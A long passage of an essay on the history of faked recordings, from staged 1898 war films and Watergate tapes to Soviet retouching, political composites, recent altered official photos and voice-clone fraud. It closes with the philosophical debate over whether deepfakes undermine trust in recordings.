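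Edward Amet of Waukegan, Illinois, took more trouble, building metal ships at one-seventieth scale and floating them in a tank in his yard. The ships had working smokestacks and guns that he fired from an electrical switchboard. Lake County History's *Edward Amet's Films 1896-1898* (2010) records that he filmed his brothers and neighbours beside a lake for battles on land. His advertisement for *The Bombardment of Matanzas* credited the view to a new telescopic lens that could take "accurate pictures at very long range". It also claimed that he had cut 600 feet of film of the engagement down to the best 100. In Philadelphia, Sigmund Lubin staged his own battle scenes and sold them as "Just Received from the Battlefield".

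These exhibitors and filmmakers lied to their buyers more plainly than the phonograph company had. It is less clear whether audiences believed them. Smith wrote that the poor lenses and two-minute running time hid the flaws, but he was writing long afterwards and was proud of the trick. According to an often repeated story, the Spanish government bought Amet's film for its military archives, but Smithsonian Magazine traces the story only to unnamed "film-history books".

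Cheering or booing a film is poor evidence that an audience believed it was real. In Rochester, New York, people threw potatoes at a genuine film of the Spanish warship Vizcaya until the theatre withdrew it. Biograph also showed stand-ins for the Maine's captain and the American consul in Havana, and the press recognised the "counterfeit presentment" but still called it "highly instructive". Audiences for films of the Boer War in South Africa behaved similarly. BFI's *A Skirmish with the Boers near Kimberley* notes that they booed and cheered what was on the screen, however it had been made.

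One better clue comes from Frederic Villiers, a British war correspondent who took a camera to the Greco-Turkish War of 1897 and believed he was the only person filming there. A friend then told him about a wonderful film of the war in which a soldier cut off an old man's head, and said that "nothing could be more positive than that". Georges Méliès had made the film in Paris. The friend seems to have believed it was real, although Villiers was known for embellishing his stories.

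*›Fake‹ in Early Non-Fiction* (Kessler, 2006) describes a case in which someone saw through a deception without needing to find a flaw in the picture. In 1898 Francis Doublier, a cameraman for the Lumière company, toured southern Russia with unrelated footage that he passed off as scenes from the Dreyfus affair, in which the French army had convicted a Jewish officer of treason. He stopped after somebody pointed out that the events dated from 1894, before the company's camera existed.

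In 1906, a British trade magazine used similar reasoning against a rival firm's film of the San Francisco earthquake. The film showed firemen hosing down the ruins, and the magazine objected that "every school-child knows" the earthquake had broken the water mains. It reported that some showmen had been forced to withdraw such films. But the magazine's owner, the Warwick Trading Company, was selling its own San Francisco film, which included a staged chase after a looter. The year before, the company had advertised staged fighting in the Balkans as the only genuine pictures of Macedonian insurgents. Kessler points out that catalogues and trade articles are evidence of how the industry used words such as "fake" and "representation", but not of how far audiences were deceived.

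### An actor as the president

In the 1930s The March of Time, an American radio programme linked to Time magazine, used actors to present the news. Orson Welles played Sigmund Freud and Agnes Moorehead played Eleanor Roosevelt. *The March of Time (radio program)* explains that scripts used people's recorded statements where possible, and that writers could "re-create" suitable dialogue where it was not. The actors rehearsed carefully to copy each person's voice.

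Roy Larsen, the programme's creator, remembered only one complaint from the people it portrayed, which came from President Franklin Roosevelt. According to KUOW's *When Actors Were the Anchors* (2014), Roosevelt's political advisers kept calling him about statements he had never made. The White House continued to complain until the programme stopped imitating him in 1937.

The advisers may have known that an actor was speaking and still assumed that he was reading Roosevelt's words, much as newspaper readers assume that a quotation is accurate. The 1896 cylinders had also used a false voice, but the words were mostly genuine. In The March of Time the words might be invented too, and the invented lines were harder to catch because they matched the president's policies.

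By 1962 even a labelled imitation of a president could draw official criticism. A Washington radio station ran promotions in which Vaughn Meader, a comedian famous for impersonating John F. Kennedy, imitated the president but gave his own name. Broadcasting Telecasting (1962) reported that Newton Minow, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, denounced this commercial use of an impersonation before he had heard it.

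### Splices and an 18½-minute gap

An impersonator had to perform a whole speech, but with magnetic tape an editor could rearrange a speaker's own recorded words to say something new. German engineers developed tape recording in the 1930s, and American studios adopted it after the Second World War. An editor could find a word by ear, cut the tape with a razor blade and join the ends with adhesive. Copying the result onto fresh tape left no physical join. Against this background, a federal court set out a strict seven-point test for admitting tapes as evidence in the McKeever case in 1958.

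A copy can still contain signs of editing. Background hum may jump in the middle of a cycle, a room's echo may stop too soon, or a speaker may seem to start a sentence without taking a breath. With an original tape, an examiner can also make the recorded tracks visible by applying a fluid containing fine magnetic particles. Recorders leave small marks where their heads switch on and off, and these differ between machines.

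The best-known examination of this kind concerned a tape of President Richard Nixon talking to his chief of staff on 20 June 1972, three days after the Watergate burglary. An 18½-minute buzz covered part of the conversation. Nixon's secretary, Rose Mary Woods, said she might have caused about five minutes of it by accident. She had been transcribing the tape on a Uher 5000 recorder when the telephone rang, and thought she had pressed the record button while keeping her foot on the pedal.

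The White House and the Watergate special prosecutor jointly nominated six experts to examine the tape for the court. In their 1974 report, The EOB Tape of June 20, 1972, they worked through several questions:

1. Was the tape an original? They found no sign that it was a copy, so its marks could show what had happened to it.
2. Which machine had made the buzz? The marks matched a Uher 5000, and probably the one Woods had used. The White House had made the original recording on a different model.
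3. Was it a single erasure? The marks showed at least five separate segments, and perhaps as many as nine.
4. Could the pedal have done it? At least five of the segments required someone to work the machine's controls by hand.
5. Had there been speech underneath? There had, but no known method could recover it.

Five or more operations by hand are much harder to explain as an accident than one slip during a telephone call, although the panel did not say who had pressed the buttons or why. Some outside engineers suggested that a faulty part in the Uher could have produced similar marks as the power cut in and out, but the panel rejected this explanation. Nobody has established who erased the tape, and in 2003 the National Archives gave up its own attempt to recover the words.

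The panel had the original tape, the suspected machine and months to work, but people who received the "Thatchergate" tape in 1983 had only an anonymous recording. On it, Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan seemed to discuss the Falklands War and nuclear weapons in Europe in damaging terms. Officials correctly judged the tape a fake but did not know who had made it. The Americans suspected Soviet propaganda, while British files released in 2014 show that intelligence officers thought Argentina or left-wing activists more likely. Officials learned the source only because journalists traced the tape to Crass, an anarchist punk band from Essex, whose members admitted assembling the conversation from broadcast clips. The Observer revealed this in January 1984.

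### Two television scandals

In November 1992 Dateline NBC, an American current affairs programme, showed a General Motors pickup truck bursting into flames when a car hit its side. The producers did not tell viewers that the testers had strapped small rocket engines beneath the truck so that any leaking fuel would catch fire. After receiving a tip, General Motors found the wrecked trucks in a junkyard and had them examined. It sued NBC in February 1993, and the network apologised on air the next day. NBC paid about $2 million towards the company's investigation, several producers lost their jobs and the president of NBC News resigned.

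Carlton Television's The Connection, shown in Britain in 1996, claimed to follow a new route for smuggling heroin from Colombia to London. In May 1998 the Guardian reported that much of it was staged. The film presented a retired bank cashier in a hotel room as a drug baron whom the film-makers had reached at great risk in a secret location. The Independent Television Commission, which licensed commercial broadcasters, investigated and fined Carlton £2 million that December.

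General Motors had a strong motive and enough money to look for the rockets. No large company stood to lose from a false story about Colombian smugglers, so that film won awards and sold abroad for well over a year. The regulator acted only after a newspaper had investigated. Both programmes dealt with real problems, which probably made the staged scenes easier to believe. Days before NBC apologised, for example, an Atlanta jury awarded $105 million to the parents of a teenager who died in a fire in one of the General Motors trucks, though an appeal court later overturned the verdict.

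Nobody seems to have properly measured viewers' trust before and after either scandal. Gallup's polls on the American media cannot isolate the effect of the NBC affair, because it happened during a long gap in the polling before 1997. Viewers kept watching Dateline, which aired several nights a week by the end of the decade. But people watch programmes for many reasons, so its popularity doesn't show that they believed everything it reported.

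### When the voice is on the telephone

Cloning software can now imitate a voice from a short sample, such as a video posted online. In a 2025 paper in Scientific Reports, Barrington, Cooper and Farid found that listeners thought a cloned voice and the real one belonged to the same person about 80% of the time. They correctly identified a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

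Fraudsters have used cloned voices on officials as well as families. In July 2025 the State Department warned its diplomats that someone imitating Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, had contacted three foreign ministers, a governor and a member of Congress. The same month, a woman in Florida told reporters that she had handed over $15,000 after hearing what sounded like her daughter sobbing about a car crash. It is hard to know how many such calls involve cloning, because victims rarely have a recording to examine. Swindlers were posing as grandchildren in trouble long before the software existed, and crying on a bad line can disguise an ordinary voice.

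A caller also avoids most of the checks described in this history. No editor hears the call before the victim does, no opposing lawyer asks for the original, and no rival has a reason to search a junkyard. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* cites the philosopher Sandy Goldberg's point that people often reason "if that were true, I would have heard about it by now". This reasoning works quite well against a fake video of a president declaring war, but it doesn't help with a crash that supposedly happened ten minutes ago, which nobody else would have reported yet. The fraudster usually also tells the victim to act at once and not tell anyone.

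The most useful defences therefore don't depend on how the voice sounds. Since 2024, the FBI has advised families to agree on a secret word. Bank customers can hang up and call the number on their card or, in Britain, dial 159 to reach most large banks. Monzo, a British bank, shows customers in its app whether a call is really from its staff. Before making a payment, companies can call the person who requested it on a number already on file and require a second employee's approval. A fraudster can still defeat a call-back, but has to take over the phone number as well as copy the voice, which is considerably more work.

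Some banks have been slower to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. In July 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Federal Reserve conference that he was terrified that some institutions still accepted a voiceprint before moving large sums. The judge in Burnley v. Valentin also relied on a familiar voice, but could hold a hearing first. A parent on the telephone has to hang up to check anything, and may believe that their child is hurt.

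## What happened when officials did the faking?

People can safely shift their trust from recordings to institutions only if the institutions are honest. In the earlier bribery example, a video became useful evidence again once a news outlet had filtered out most of the fakes. If the outlet had been making the fakes, its approval would have been no evidence that a video was real, and viewers who relied on it would have been worse off than those who ignored it.

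### Removing people from Soviet photographs

David King, a former art director of the London Sunday Times, collected Soviet photographs for decades. In *The Commissar Vanishes* (1997), he printed doctored pictures beside the originals. After Stalin's police killed a rival or former comrade, retouchers often removed the victim from photographs with scalpel and airbrush, according to Index on Censorship's *The Commissar Vanishes* (2017). They then had to invent whatever the victim had blocked from view. A firing squad shot the Soviet official Abel Yenukidze during the purges of 1936–1938. The Hoover Institution describes a group portrait in which retouchers removed him and had to make up part of another man's suit.

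Soviet retouchers replaced Leon Trotsky and Lev Kamenev with a set of steps in a well-known photograph of Lenin giving a speech. A review in Revolutionary History of David King's book *The Commissar Vanishes* describes such retouching as often incompetent. Other photographs were altered more than once. The summary from the book's publisher, Thames & Hudson, mentions a 1919 photograph of Lenin in a crowd of Bolsheviks that became a portrait of Lenin and Stalin, and later of Stalin alone.

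Thames & Hudson attributes the removals to Stalin's orders, but he may not have chosen each picture himself. King describes an informal system in which a quiet hint from someone senior to an editor was enough. Party workers went through the state's photographic archives, and Glavlit, the censorship office, vetted what publishers printed. Soviet pictures may well have been checked more than American news photographs, but the checkers were looking for people who had been disgraced.

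No pollster asked Soviet citizens whether they believed the faked photographs, so the best evidence from King's collection is what people did to their own books. It was dangerous to own a portrait of an "enemy of the people", so owners cut faces out or covered them with ink. The designer Alexander Rodchenko did this to his copy of an album about Uzbekistan he had designed. These owners knew the faces had been there, so the official version can't have deceived them, though it may have frightened them. A child who first saw pictures of the revolution in a 1940 schoolbook had nothing to compare them with and could easily have believed them.

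NewseumED's *Photographic Lies in Stalin's Russia*, an exhibition based on King's work, concludes that the photo censors "ultimately failed". But King's book appeared in the West more than forty years after Stalin's death. Adams (2014) points out that the book exists only because some unaltered originals survived in print. It could not include a retouched picture if every original had disappeared.

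### The senator and the Communist

In 1950 Joseph McCarthy, a Republican senator, claimed that Communists had infiltrated the State Department. Millard Tydings, a Democratic senator from Maryland, led the investigation, and his committee's majority report called the charges "a fraud and a hoax". Tydings ran for re-election against John Marshall Butler that November. In the last days of the campaign, Butler's side distributed 303,206 copies of a four-page tabloid called From the Record. A picture on the last page showed Tydings listening closely to Earl Browder, a Communist leader.

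A Senate inquiry took evidence from the people who made the picture and published its findings in *Maryland Senatorial Election of 1950* (Senate Committee on Rules and Administration, 1951). Garvin Tankersley, an assistant managing editor at the Washington Times-Herald, already had genuine photographs of Tydings and Browder at Tydings's hearings, but the two men were not close enough together. His staff reversed and trimmed a 1950 photograph of Browder testifying, fitted it against a 1938 photograph of Tydings listening to election returns, and photographed the combination.

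The caption did call it a "composite picture". It also said that Browder had been "cajoled" into clearing people accused of disloyalty, and that Tydings had replied, "Oh, thank you, sir." McCarthy later defended the tabloid by quoting the transcript, in which Tydings says only "Thank you, sir."

The newspaper's lawyers had checked the tabloid for libel and approved it. Tankersley told the senators that he saw nothing wrong with the picture, but conceded that it was not a usual newspaper illustration. The ban on faking news photographs apparently did not apply to work the paper printed for a political campaign.

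The tabloid also gave a false account of its origin. It said its sponsor was Young Democrats for Butler, a group of about six people whose chairman first saw it after it was distributed. The Butler campaign had paid for it, and McCarthy's staff had supplied some of the photographs and text. If trust moves to institutions, people should ask who is vouching for a picture. Voters who asked that here would have found a group of Democrats criticising a Democrat, which probably made the attack more believable.

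The four senators who held the hearings, two from each party, condemned the picture as "a shocking abuse" of the First Amendment's spirit. They did not recommend removing Butler, because the Senate had no rule against such conduct when he ran. But they called for a law against misleading composites in campaigns, including voice recordings and films. McCarthy agreed that composites were generally improper, but argued that this one gave a fair idea of how Tydings had treated Browder.

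### Did the picture cost Tydings his seat?

Ghosts of DC's *How Joe McCarthy's Doctored Photo Ended Sen. Millard Tydings in 1950* (2026) takes the popular view that the photo ended Tydings's Senate career. The Senate inquiry was more cautious, concluding that the tabloid that carried the photo had some effect as a whole but did not alone decide the election.

Butler won by 43,111 votes, so to decide the election, the picture would have had to make about 21,600 people switch from Tydings to Butler. That is one for every fourteen copies distributed, which seems a lot for a small picture on the last page. The Democratic candidate for governor lost by about 94,000 votes on the same day, according to the official returns in the Maryland State Archives' *Maryland Manual, 1951-52*. Tydings did much better, although the tabloid attacked only him.

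Tydings did not blame the picture at first. Within days of the election he told a magazine that a bitter primary for governor had split his party, and that the propaganda against him was "secondary". William Jenner, a Republican senator defending Butler's victory, reprinted the interview in *Maryland Senatorial Election of 1950* (Jenner, 1951). Jenner had a reason to choose it, but Tydings gave the interview before he had made a formal complaint. Time's election report attributed his defeat mostly to the charge that he had whitewashed the State Department, which voters could hear on the radio without seeing the tabloid.

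*Red Scare?* (Berinsky and Lenz, 2014) found little evidence that McCarthy's attacks affected elections, using results from across the twentieth century to estimate how candidates would normally have done. Maryland may be an exception. It was one of three races out of twelve in which McCarthy's efforts appeared to hurt the Democrat, according to Good Authority's summary of an earlier version of the study. But that estimate covers everything McCarthy did in Maryland, so it cannot isolate the effect of one photograph.

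Berinsky and Lenz argue that politicians took such defeats as proof of McCarthy's popularity and were afraid to oppose him. If so, the campaign against Tydings mattered partly because other senators thought it had worked, whether or not it had changed many votes.

### The palace photograph

On Sunday 10 March 2024, Britain's Mother's Day, Kensington Palace issued a photograph of Catherine, Princess of Wales, with her three children. It was the first official picture of her since abdominal surgery nearly two months earlier, and rumours about her health had been spreading. The palace said Prince William had taken it. News agencies sent it to their clients before someone noticed that part of Princess Charlotte's left hand did not line up.

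The Associated Press (AP) issued a *photo kill*, the trade term for a notice that withdraws an image and tells clients to delete it. The agency wrote that "it appears that the source has manipulated the image" and that no replacement would follow, according to Melley's AP report. Reuters, Getty and Agence France-Presse (AFP) also withdrew the picture that day. PA, Britain's national agency, asked the palace for an explanation and killed the picture on Monday when none came. Also on Monday, Catherine apologised and said she had edited the photograph herself. PBS reported that the palace refused to release the original and that there was no suggestion that the picture as a whole was fake.

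Phil Chetwynd, AFP's global news director, told the BBC that the palace was "absolutely not" a trusted source any more. In remarks quoted by the NZ Herald, he said that AFP withdrew a picture for manipulation perhaps once a year, and that the earlier cases had come from the North Korean or Iranian news agency. PetaPixel's headline, *Photo Agencies Compare Royal Family to North Korea After Kate Editing Scandal* (2024), goes further than those remarks. Chetwynd told E! News in a statement that AFP would still use the palace's pictures, but with "heightened scrutiny and editing checks".

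The agencies had sent the picture out before they examined it closely, presumably because it came from the palace. AFP's editors then began making checks they had skipped before, which fits the definition of lost trust at the start of this history. Chetwynd also told staff to be more careful with other trusted sources.

### The protester's tears

On 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that had disrupted a church service in Minnesota. Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary, posted a photograph of the arrest in which Levy Armstrong's expression was neutral. The White House then posted an altered version in which she seemed to be sobbing, according to CBS News' *White House posts an altered photo of Minnesota protester's arrest*. NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist* notes that the altered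 image was highly realistic and had no watermark or other sign of alteration.

News organisations put the two versions side by side. Her lawyer said she had been "calm and composed", and Fortune (2026) reported that the next day she released her own video of the arrest. Kaelan Dorr, a White House deputy communications director, responded on X, "The memes will continue." The Daily Beast quoted the rest of the post, which accused critics of defending "perpetrators of heinous crimes".

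Calling this image a meme fails as a defence for people who saw only the White House's version. They saw a realistic picture of a real arrest on a government account and had no way to tell that the tears were false. The defence had some basis, because the White House had often posted cartoonish AI images that nobody would take for photographs.

### Who could compare and publish?

Journalists exposed the White House picture quickly because another official had already published the original, and they could print the comparison without anyone's permission. Some Soviet citizens had originals at home, but they could not publish them and were safer destroying them. The palace withheld its original, so the agencies had to rely on a visible mistake and might have missed a neater edit.

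A free press can do little to check official images when only the government can photograph an event. In November 2025 AP distributed a North Korean government photograph of Kim Jong Un at a state funeral. BTA's *North Korea Kim Yong Nam* (2025) reproduces the caption, in which AP warned that independent journalists had not been given access and that it could not verify the content. Editors could tell from the caption who had supplied the picture, but not whether it was accurate.

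Rival newsrooms that share a supplier also check each other less than they seem to. Baig and Kietzmann (2026), in *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets*, describe how AI-generated pictures from an agency called SalamPix fooled several international outlets, including their employer, the German broadcaster DW. Because the outlets had all trusted the same agency, a reader who saw the pictures in several respectable places could have mistaken repetition for confirmation.

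Even a check that works may come too late or do the forger little harm. Tydings answered the tabloid on the eve of the election, but the Senate did not hear how the composite was made until the following year, and Butler kept his seat. The palace wanted news agencies to distribute its pictures, so AFP could penalize it by treating them with suspicion. The White House can reach the public through its own account, so losing an agency's trust hurts it less. It may still suffer later if people dismiss its genuine pictures, and that distrust would also make it easier for others to exploit the liar's dividend.

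### Can a controlled public protect itself?

People who live under censorship may learn to discount official pictures without help from a rival newspaper. American researchers interviewed Soviet refugees in 1950 and 1951, and many said that word of mouth was more reliable than the official press. A Soviet joke about the two main newspapers, Pravda ("Truth") and Izvestia ("News"), was that there was no news in Truth and no truth in News. Neither the interviews nor the joke is strong evidence about the whole population. Refugees were probably more sceptical than those who stayed, and readers can laugh at a newspaper and still believe much of what it prints.

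A Soviet photograph printed in 1940 would have shown no Trotsky whether or not he had been there, so his absence from the picture was almost no evidence that he had been absent from the event. A reader who knew how the archives worked would have drawn no conclusion from it. That reader would have avoided a false belief but still would not have known who had stood beside Lenin. Such readers might also have doubted accurate official pictures, because they could not tell which ones had been altered without seeing the originals.

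A government does not necessarily need people to believe its pictures. In a survey of Chinese students published in 2015, the political scientist Haifeng Huang found that those with more exposure to state propaganda were more likely to think the government strong and less willing to take part in dissent, but no more satisfied with the political system. Retouched photographs may have had a similar effect on Soviet citizens who knew they were false.

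## Does trust in a recording rest on the machine or on people?

Soviet readers who discounted an official photograph were judging the officials who released it, although a camera had made the original picture. Someone looking at a photograph of a friend's new baby doesn't seem to judge anybody. Philosophers disagree about which case is normal, and the answer affects how much harm fakes can do. If people trust recordings because of how cameras work, software that imitates a camera's output removes that reason. If they trust how other people make and pass on recordings, their trust may last as long as enough of those people behave well.

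### Seeing Queen Victoria's dog

In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, the philosopher Regina Rini (2020) explains a claim that Kendall Walton made in 1984 using two pictures of Queen Victoria's dog Looty, an 1861 painting by Friedrich Keyl and an 1865 photograph by William Bambridge. On Walton's view, someone who looks at the photograph literally sees Looty across time, much as someone with a telescope sees a ship across space, while someone who looks at the painting sees only Keyl's version of her.

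Many philosophers find it odd to say that anyone can now see a dog that died 140 years ago, and Walton was not making a point about knowledge. Dan Cavedon-Taylor made one in 2013 that doesn't depend on the claim that people see the dog. He argued that a photograph gives *perceptual knowledge*, the kind people get by looking, while a handmade picture gives only *testimonial knowledge*, because viewers have to rely on the artist's skill and honesty. In a later survey, he adds that people believe both photographs and speakers by default, but insincerity undermines trust only in the speaker, as in Moran's example of the park.

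Rini describes a painting she saw in Berlin, Leo von Klenze's 1857 view of a ruined temple at Agrigento, in Sicily. She had been there, and something about the painting seemed wrong. When she looked up a photograph, she realised that Klenze had painted a view that doesn't exist. She believed the photograph over the painting at once, as Cavedon-Taylor would predict. But nobody had much reason to fake a picture of that ruin, and the gallery's text confirmed that Klenze had moved the temple. She might have been slower to believe a photograph from a hotel advertising its view.

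This theory explains why Talbot's clock dial is good evidence, and why jurors treated photographs as proof even when judges called them illustrations. It explains less about pictures that mislead even though the camera worked properly, such as Gardner's photograph of a sharpshooter at Gettysburg.

Colour film is a harder case for the view that trust rests on the machine. Until the 1980s, manufacturers and laboratories set up film and processing to reproduce white skin, checking the results against reference cards that showed pale women. *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* points out that the resulting photographs often hid dark faces in artificial shadow. This could happen without any photographer lying. The philosopher Robert Hopkins allows for such cases by saying that a photograph is about as reliable as one's own eyes if people made and reproduced it to normal photographic standards.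 That seems right, but it means that even the machine view depends on people doing their jobs.

### Rini's argument, step by step

Rini's own interest is in what recordings do for ordinary speech. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People rely on testimony for much of what they know. This is reasonable partly because speakers who lie, or who don't know what they are talking about, risk their reputations.
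2. Recordings expose false statements. Rini calls this *acute correction*.
3. Because a device might be running at any time, speakers have a reason to be honest and careful even when nobody is recording. This is *passive regulation*.
4. Recordings can do both jobs only if they have more authority than testimony. A recording that depends on somebody's word is just one more statement in the dispute.
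5. Deepfakes make recordings depend on somebody's word.
6. Recordings therefore lose their power to correct speakers, and speakers have less reason to tell the truth.

Rini calls the role that recordings play in the second and third steps the *epistemic backstop*. In 2018 Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's finance ministry, denied sexually harassing a reporter, who then released an audio recording. Fukuda replied that he couldn't tell whether the voice was his, since he only heard it "through my own body". The public did not believe him, and he soon resigned.

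Her example of passive regulation is a threat that backfired. After firing FBI director James Comey in May 2017, Donald Trump tweeted that Comey had better hope there were no "tapes" of their conversations. A month later, Trump admitted that he had made none. Many observers took this as support for Comey, who had good reason to be accurate because he had known that a recording might surface.

Rini expects the damage to come through *backstop crises*, public disputes over whether a recording is genuine. Suppose a politician says something disgraceful in a video interview, and her staff insist that an actor was using her face and voice. Experts argue for weeks about a blink in the video, and viewers side with their party. Even viewers who correctly reject the staff's story learn that someone can plausibly challenge a recording. This damage can therefore happen without anyone believing a fake.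 Rini's argument applies only to public events, since few people expect anyone to record what they say at home.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, and the Kentucky dealer who sold Bryan's records in 1908 was already relying on the second. The evidence for the third is weaker. Rini suspects that people make fewer false statements than they did before recording became common, but she offers no measurement.

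### Does a check have to be independent of everyone?

The argument depends most on its fourth step, which is too strong. Joshua Habgood-Coote suggests in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Apocalypse* that different sources of testimony may check one another, without any of them needing special authority. Rini's most famous example supports him. In 1974 Richard Nixon had to resign after the release of a "smoking gun" tape, on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's Watergate inquiry. Besides recognizing his voice, listeners knew that Nixon's own equipment had made the tape and that he had handed it over only after a long legal fight, so he was unlikely to have forged evidence against himself.

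The tape's authority depended on many people, but not on the word of anyone who wanted to ruin Nixon. It is much easier for a recording to be independent of those with a stake in the dispute than of everybody, and many recordings can still meet that weaker requirement. Courts worked this way for decades, and the photographs that helped convict Edward Cowley formally had no more standing than a witness's word.

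A narrower claim still holds for recordings of unknown origin. Fifty years ago, an anonymous tape of a president plotting a crime would have been alarming because few people could have faked it. Today, such a tape is little more than an accusation until someone can say where it came from.

Rini considers the objection that people have known for decades how easy it is to alter photographs, yet still trust one another. Part of her answer is that video has served as a backstop for photographs. In late 2019, a picture seemed to show Joe Biden nibbling his wife's finger at a campaign rally. A journalist who doubted it looked for a video and found one that showed something only slightly less strange. On her account, photographs may already have lost their special standing, and few people noticed because video was available. Rini told Axios that "we're falling down one ledge at a time" and that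 she wasn't sure there was another ledge after video.

Courts and newspapers used photographs for most of a century before video was common enough to check them. When somebody doubted a photograph, they usually turned to a witness or the original negative. This history gives little support to the idea that people trust a recording only when a more advanced machine can back it up, so video may not need such a machine now.

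Another of Rini's answers, that one recording can corroborate another, has held up better. In 2016 Trump's campaign denied that its manager, Corey Lewandowski, had grabbed a reporter, and claimed that no camera had captured the alleged incident. Reporters found two videos of it from different angles. The videos were convincing because hardly anyone could have faked a matching pair in the time available. Keith Raymond Harris, in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, accepts that AI could in principle mass-produce videos that agree with one another. A second recording therefore adds much less support now than it did in 2016, unless it comes from someone unconnected to the source of the first.

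### Fallis and the rate of false positives

In *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes*, Don Fallis raises a similar worry without asking whether video resembles seeing or hearsay. On his account of signals, the basis for the earlier example of the official and the bribe, deepfakes make genuine videos less informative by raising the rate of *false positives*, meaning videos of events that never took place.

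This loss is a matter of degree because video can carry less information without becoming a different kind of evidence. Paintings, witnesses and videos can all be compared by how much information they carry, and that amount can change for each of them. A video carries some information as long as it is even slightly more likely to appear when the event is real than when it isn't. Good filtering can also reverse the loss, as the news outlet's did in the bribery example.

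A difference in degree can still be a very large loss. Habgood-Coote calls the change "merely quantitative" and says it doesn't support talk of losing touch with a common reality. But if a medical test goes from one false alarm in a thousand to one in fifty, the patient loses something important, even though it is still the same sort of test.

Matthews and Kidd, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, describe how fakes may deprive people of knowledge even when they believe nothing false. In 2019 researchers added fake tumours to hospital scans and tested whether three radiologists could spot them. Matthews and Kidd imagine a radiologist who correctly concludes that a scan shows no tumour, without knowing that a hacker has inserted tumours into the other scans in the batch. She read the scan well, but they hesitate to say that she *knows* it is healthy, because she could easily have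 picked up one of the altered scans instead. Philosophers compare such cases to that of a driver who happens to look at the only real barn in a valley full of painted barn fronts.

Whether or not she has knowledge in the strict sense, her hospital would want to know how many scans the hacker had changed, which is Fallis's question again. But the answer depends on which scans she counts. The rate of forgery may be close to 100% in that batch and near zero across the whole hospital. Likewise, the share of fakes among all the clips on the internet is a poor guide to the clips on the evening news. Fallis is right about what a fake does to the value of a video, but a viewer can't apply Fallis's account without knowing something about where the video came from.

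Newspaper photographs did not become nearly worthless as evidence once photographers could alter them on a laptop, which suggests that the difficulty of faking them was not the only thing that had kept fakes rare.

### Thermometers and the people behind them

According to Dominic Lopes, newspaper photographs kept their value because journalism punishes manipulation. Habgood-Coote combines this with Sandy Goldberg's work on instruments. Someone who reads a thermometer relies on the people who designed, made and maintained it, though they aren't taking any particular person's word for the temperature. They can't sensibly blame the thermometer if it is wrong, but they are entitled to expect those people to do their work properly. Goldberg calls this reliance *diffuse* because it is spread over a whole practice.

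If cameras are like thermometers, people relied on a practice with rules and never had to choose between trusting their own eyes and trusting one photographer. Someone who passes off a fake as real breaks those rules, and the damage depends on how common such breaches are. Deepfakes add to them, but people were already breaking the rules with misleading edits and false captions.

This describes the courts better than either simpler view. Under both the silent witness theory and the McKeever test, judges asked about the equipment and about the people who ran it and kept the recording, almost the same things Goldberg lists.

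Habgood-Coote goes further, arguing that anyone who thinks deepfakes make video unreliable must also doubt recordings in general, because manipulation has always been widespread. This doesn't follow, because the share of fakes may rise far above its 1890 level. Readers in 1890 may also have been wrong to rely on newspaper pictures, or may not have relied on them much.

Habgood-Coote also criticises the debate for *technochauvinism*, by which he means treating social problems as technical ones, expecting too much of software and forgetting the people who build and run it. Writers ask how anyone could detect a perfect fake of a president, and pay less attention to who makes fakes and whom they hurt. The security firm Deeptrace counted about 15,000 deepfakes online in 2019, and 96% were pornography. Detection software does little for the woman in such a video, since viewers often already know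 it is fake. Habgood-Coote would rather take down the tools and forums, remove the profit, and make "deepfake" a term of disgrace, as press photographers did with "faking".

Detectors don't remove the need to trust people. *Synthetic Media Detection, the Wheel, and the Burden of Proof* compares using AI to identify fakes to an ancient puzzle. To know that a test is reliable, we need cases we have already sorted correctly, but to sort them we need a reliable test. Technology also affects how well social rules work, though, because it determines what people can get away with.

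### What if the fakes are good?

When Habgood-Coote published this argument in 2023, he could point to a fake President Zelensky whose head was off-centre on his neck and a fake Putin whose teeth popped in and out. He stressed that a realistic fake video required many images of the target, a powerful computer and often a skilled impersonator. In a blog post for Cardiff University that January, he called the existing technology "something of a disappointment".

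That is no longer true, as cloned voices and the White House's altered arrest photograph show. This has greatly weakened one of his proposed remedies, which was to undermine the practical knowledge needed to make realistic fakes. People need much less of that knowledge when software supplies the skill.

Lopes assumed that anyone could alter a photograph, and explained trust by what happens to professionals who do. This main argument doesn't obviously depend on fakes being crude, but employers can punish only the fakes that somebody notices. Walski and Hajj lost their work because others could see duplicated elements in their pictures. To detect a flawless fake, an editor would need the raw file, another photographer's pictures of the same scene or a suspicious colleague. Newsrooms that have such checks can still enforce their rules, but those that relied on readers to spot fakes will struggle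 to do so.

Professional rules also do little about strangers. Many of the recordings people now see come from accounts they know nothing about, run by people with no editor and no job to lose. The thermometer comparison fails here because a well-run factory is a reason to believe the thermometer in your hand, but not a temperature that a stranger texts you. Similarly, people could share fakes that no camera had made even if every camera worked perfectly.

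Ordinary people have their own norms. A man who sent his family a fabricated voice message from a dying aunt would have to face them afterwards. That prospect probably deters many people from faking private recordings, even without a professional body. It doesn't work when the sender is anonymous or when a fraudster imitates the aunt's voice.

### Ranking the sources

Harris responds to the problem of strangers by arguing that we should believe them less. He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Barry Stroud, in which a man wakes in a locked room full of televisions. The man can check whether the screens agree with one another, but he can't compare any of them with the world outside. People watching footage of a distant war are in a somewhat similar position, except that they can find out who is showing it to them. Harris says that a video from a reputable news organisation is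 powerful evidence, while one from an anonymous account is weak evidence even if it looks real. In an earlier paper, *Video on demand* (2021), he says that audiences may find a poor video compelling if they trust whoever delivers it.

Habgood-Coote notes that, from Rini's point of view, this concedes her point. If viewers must ask who sent a video before they believe it, they are treating it as testimony, just as she feared. Harris replies that they always should have asked, because lookalikes and false captions are older than deepfakes. Rini and Harris disagree less about what viewers should do now than about what they used to do. Hull already behaved as Harris recommends when checking the shadows on Mumler's ghosts. The people who asked the gallerist where George Washington Wilson's imaginary party had gathered behaved more as Rini describes.

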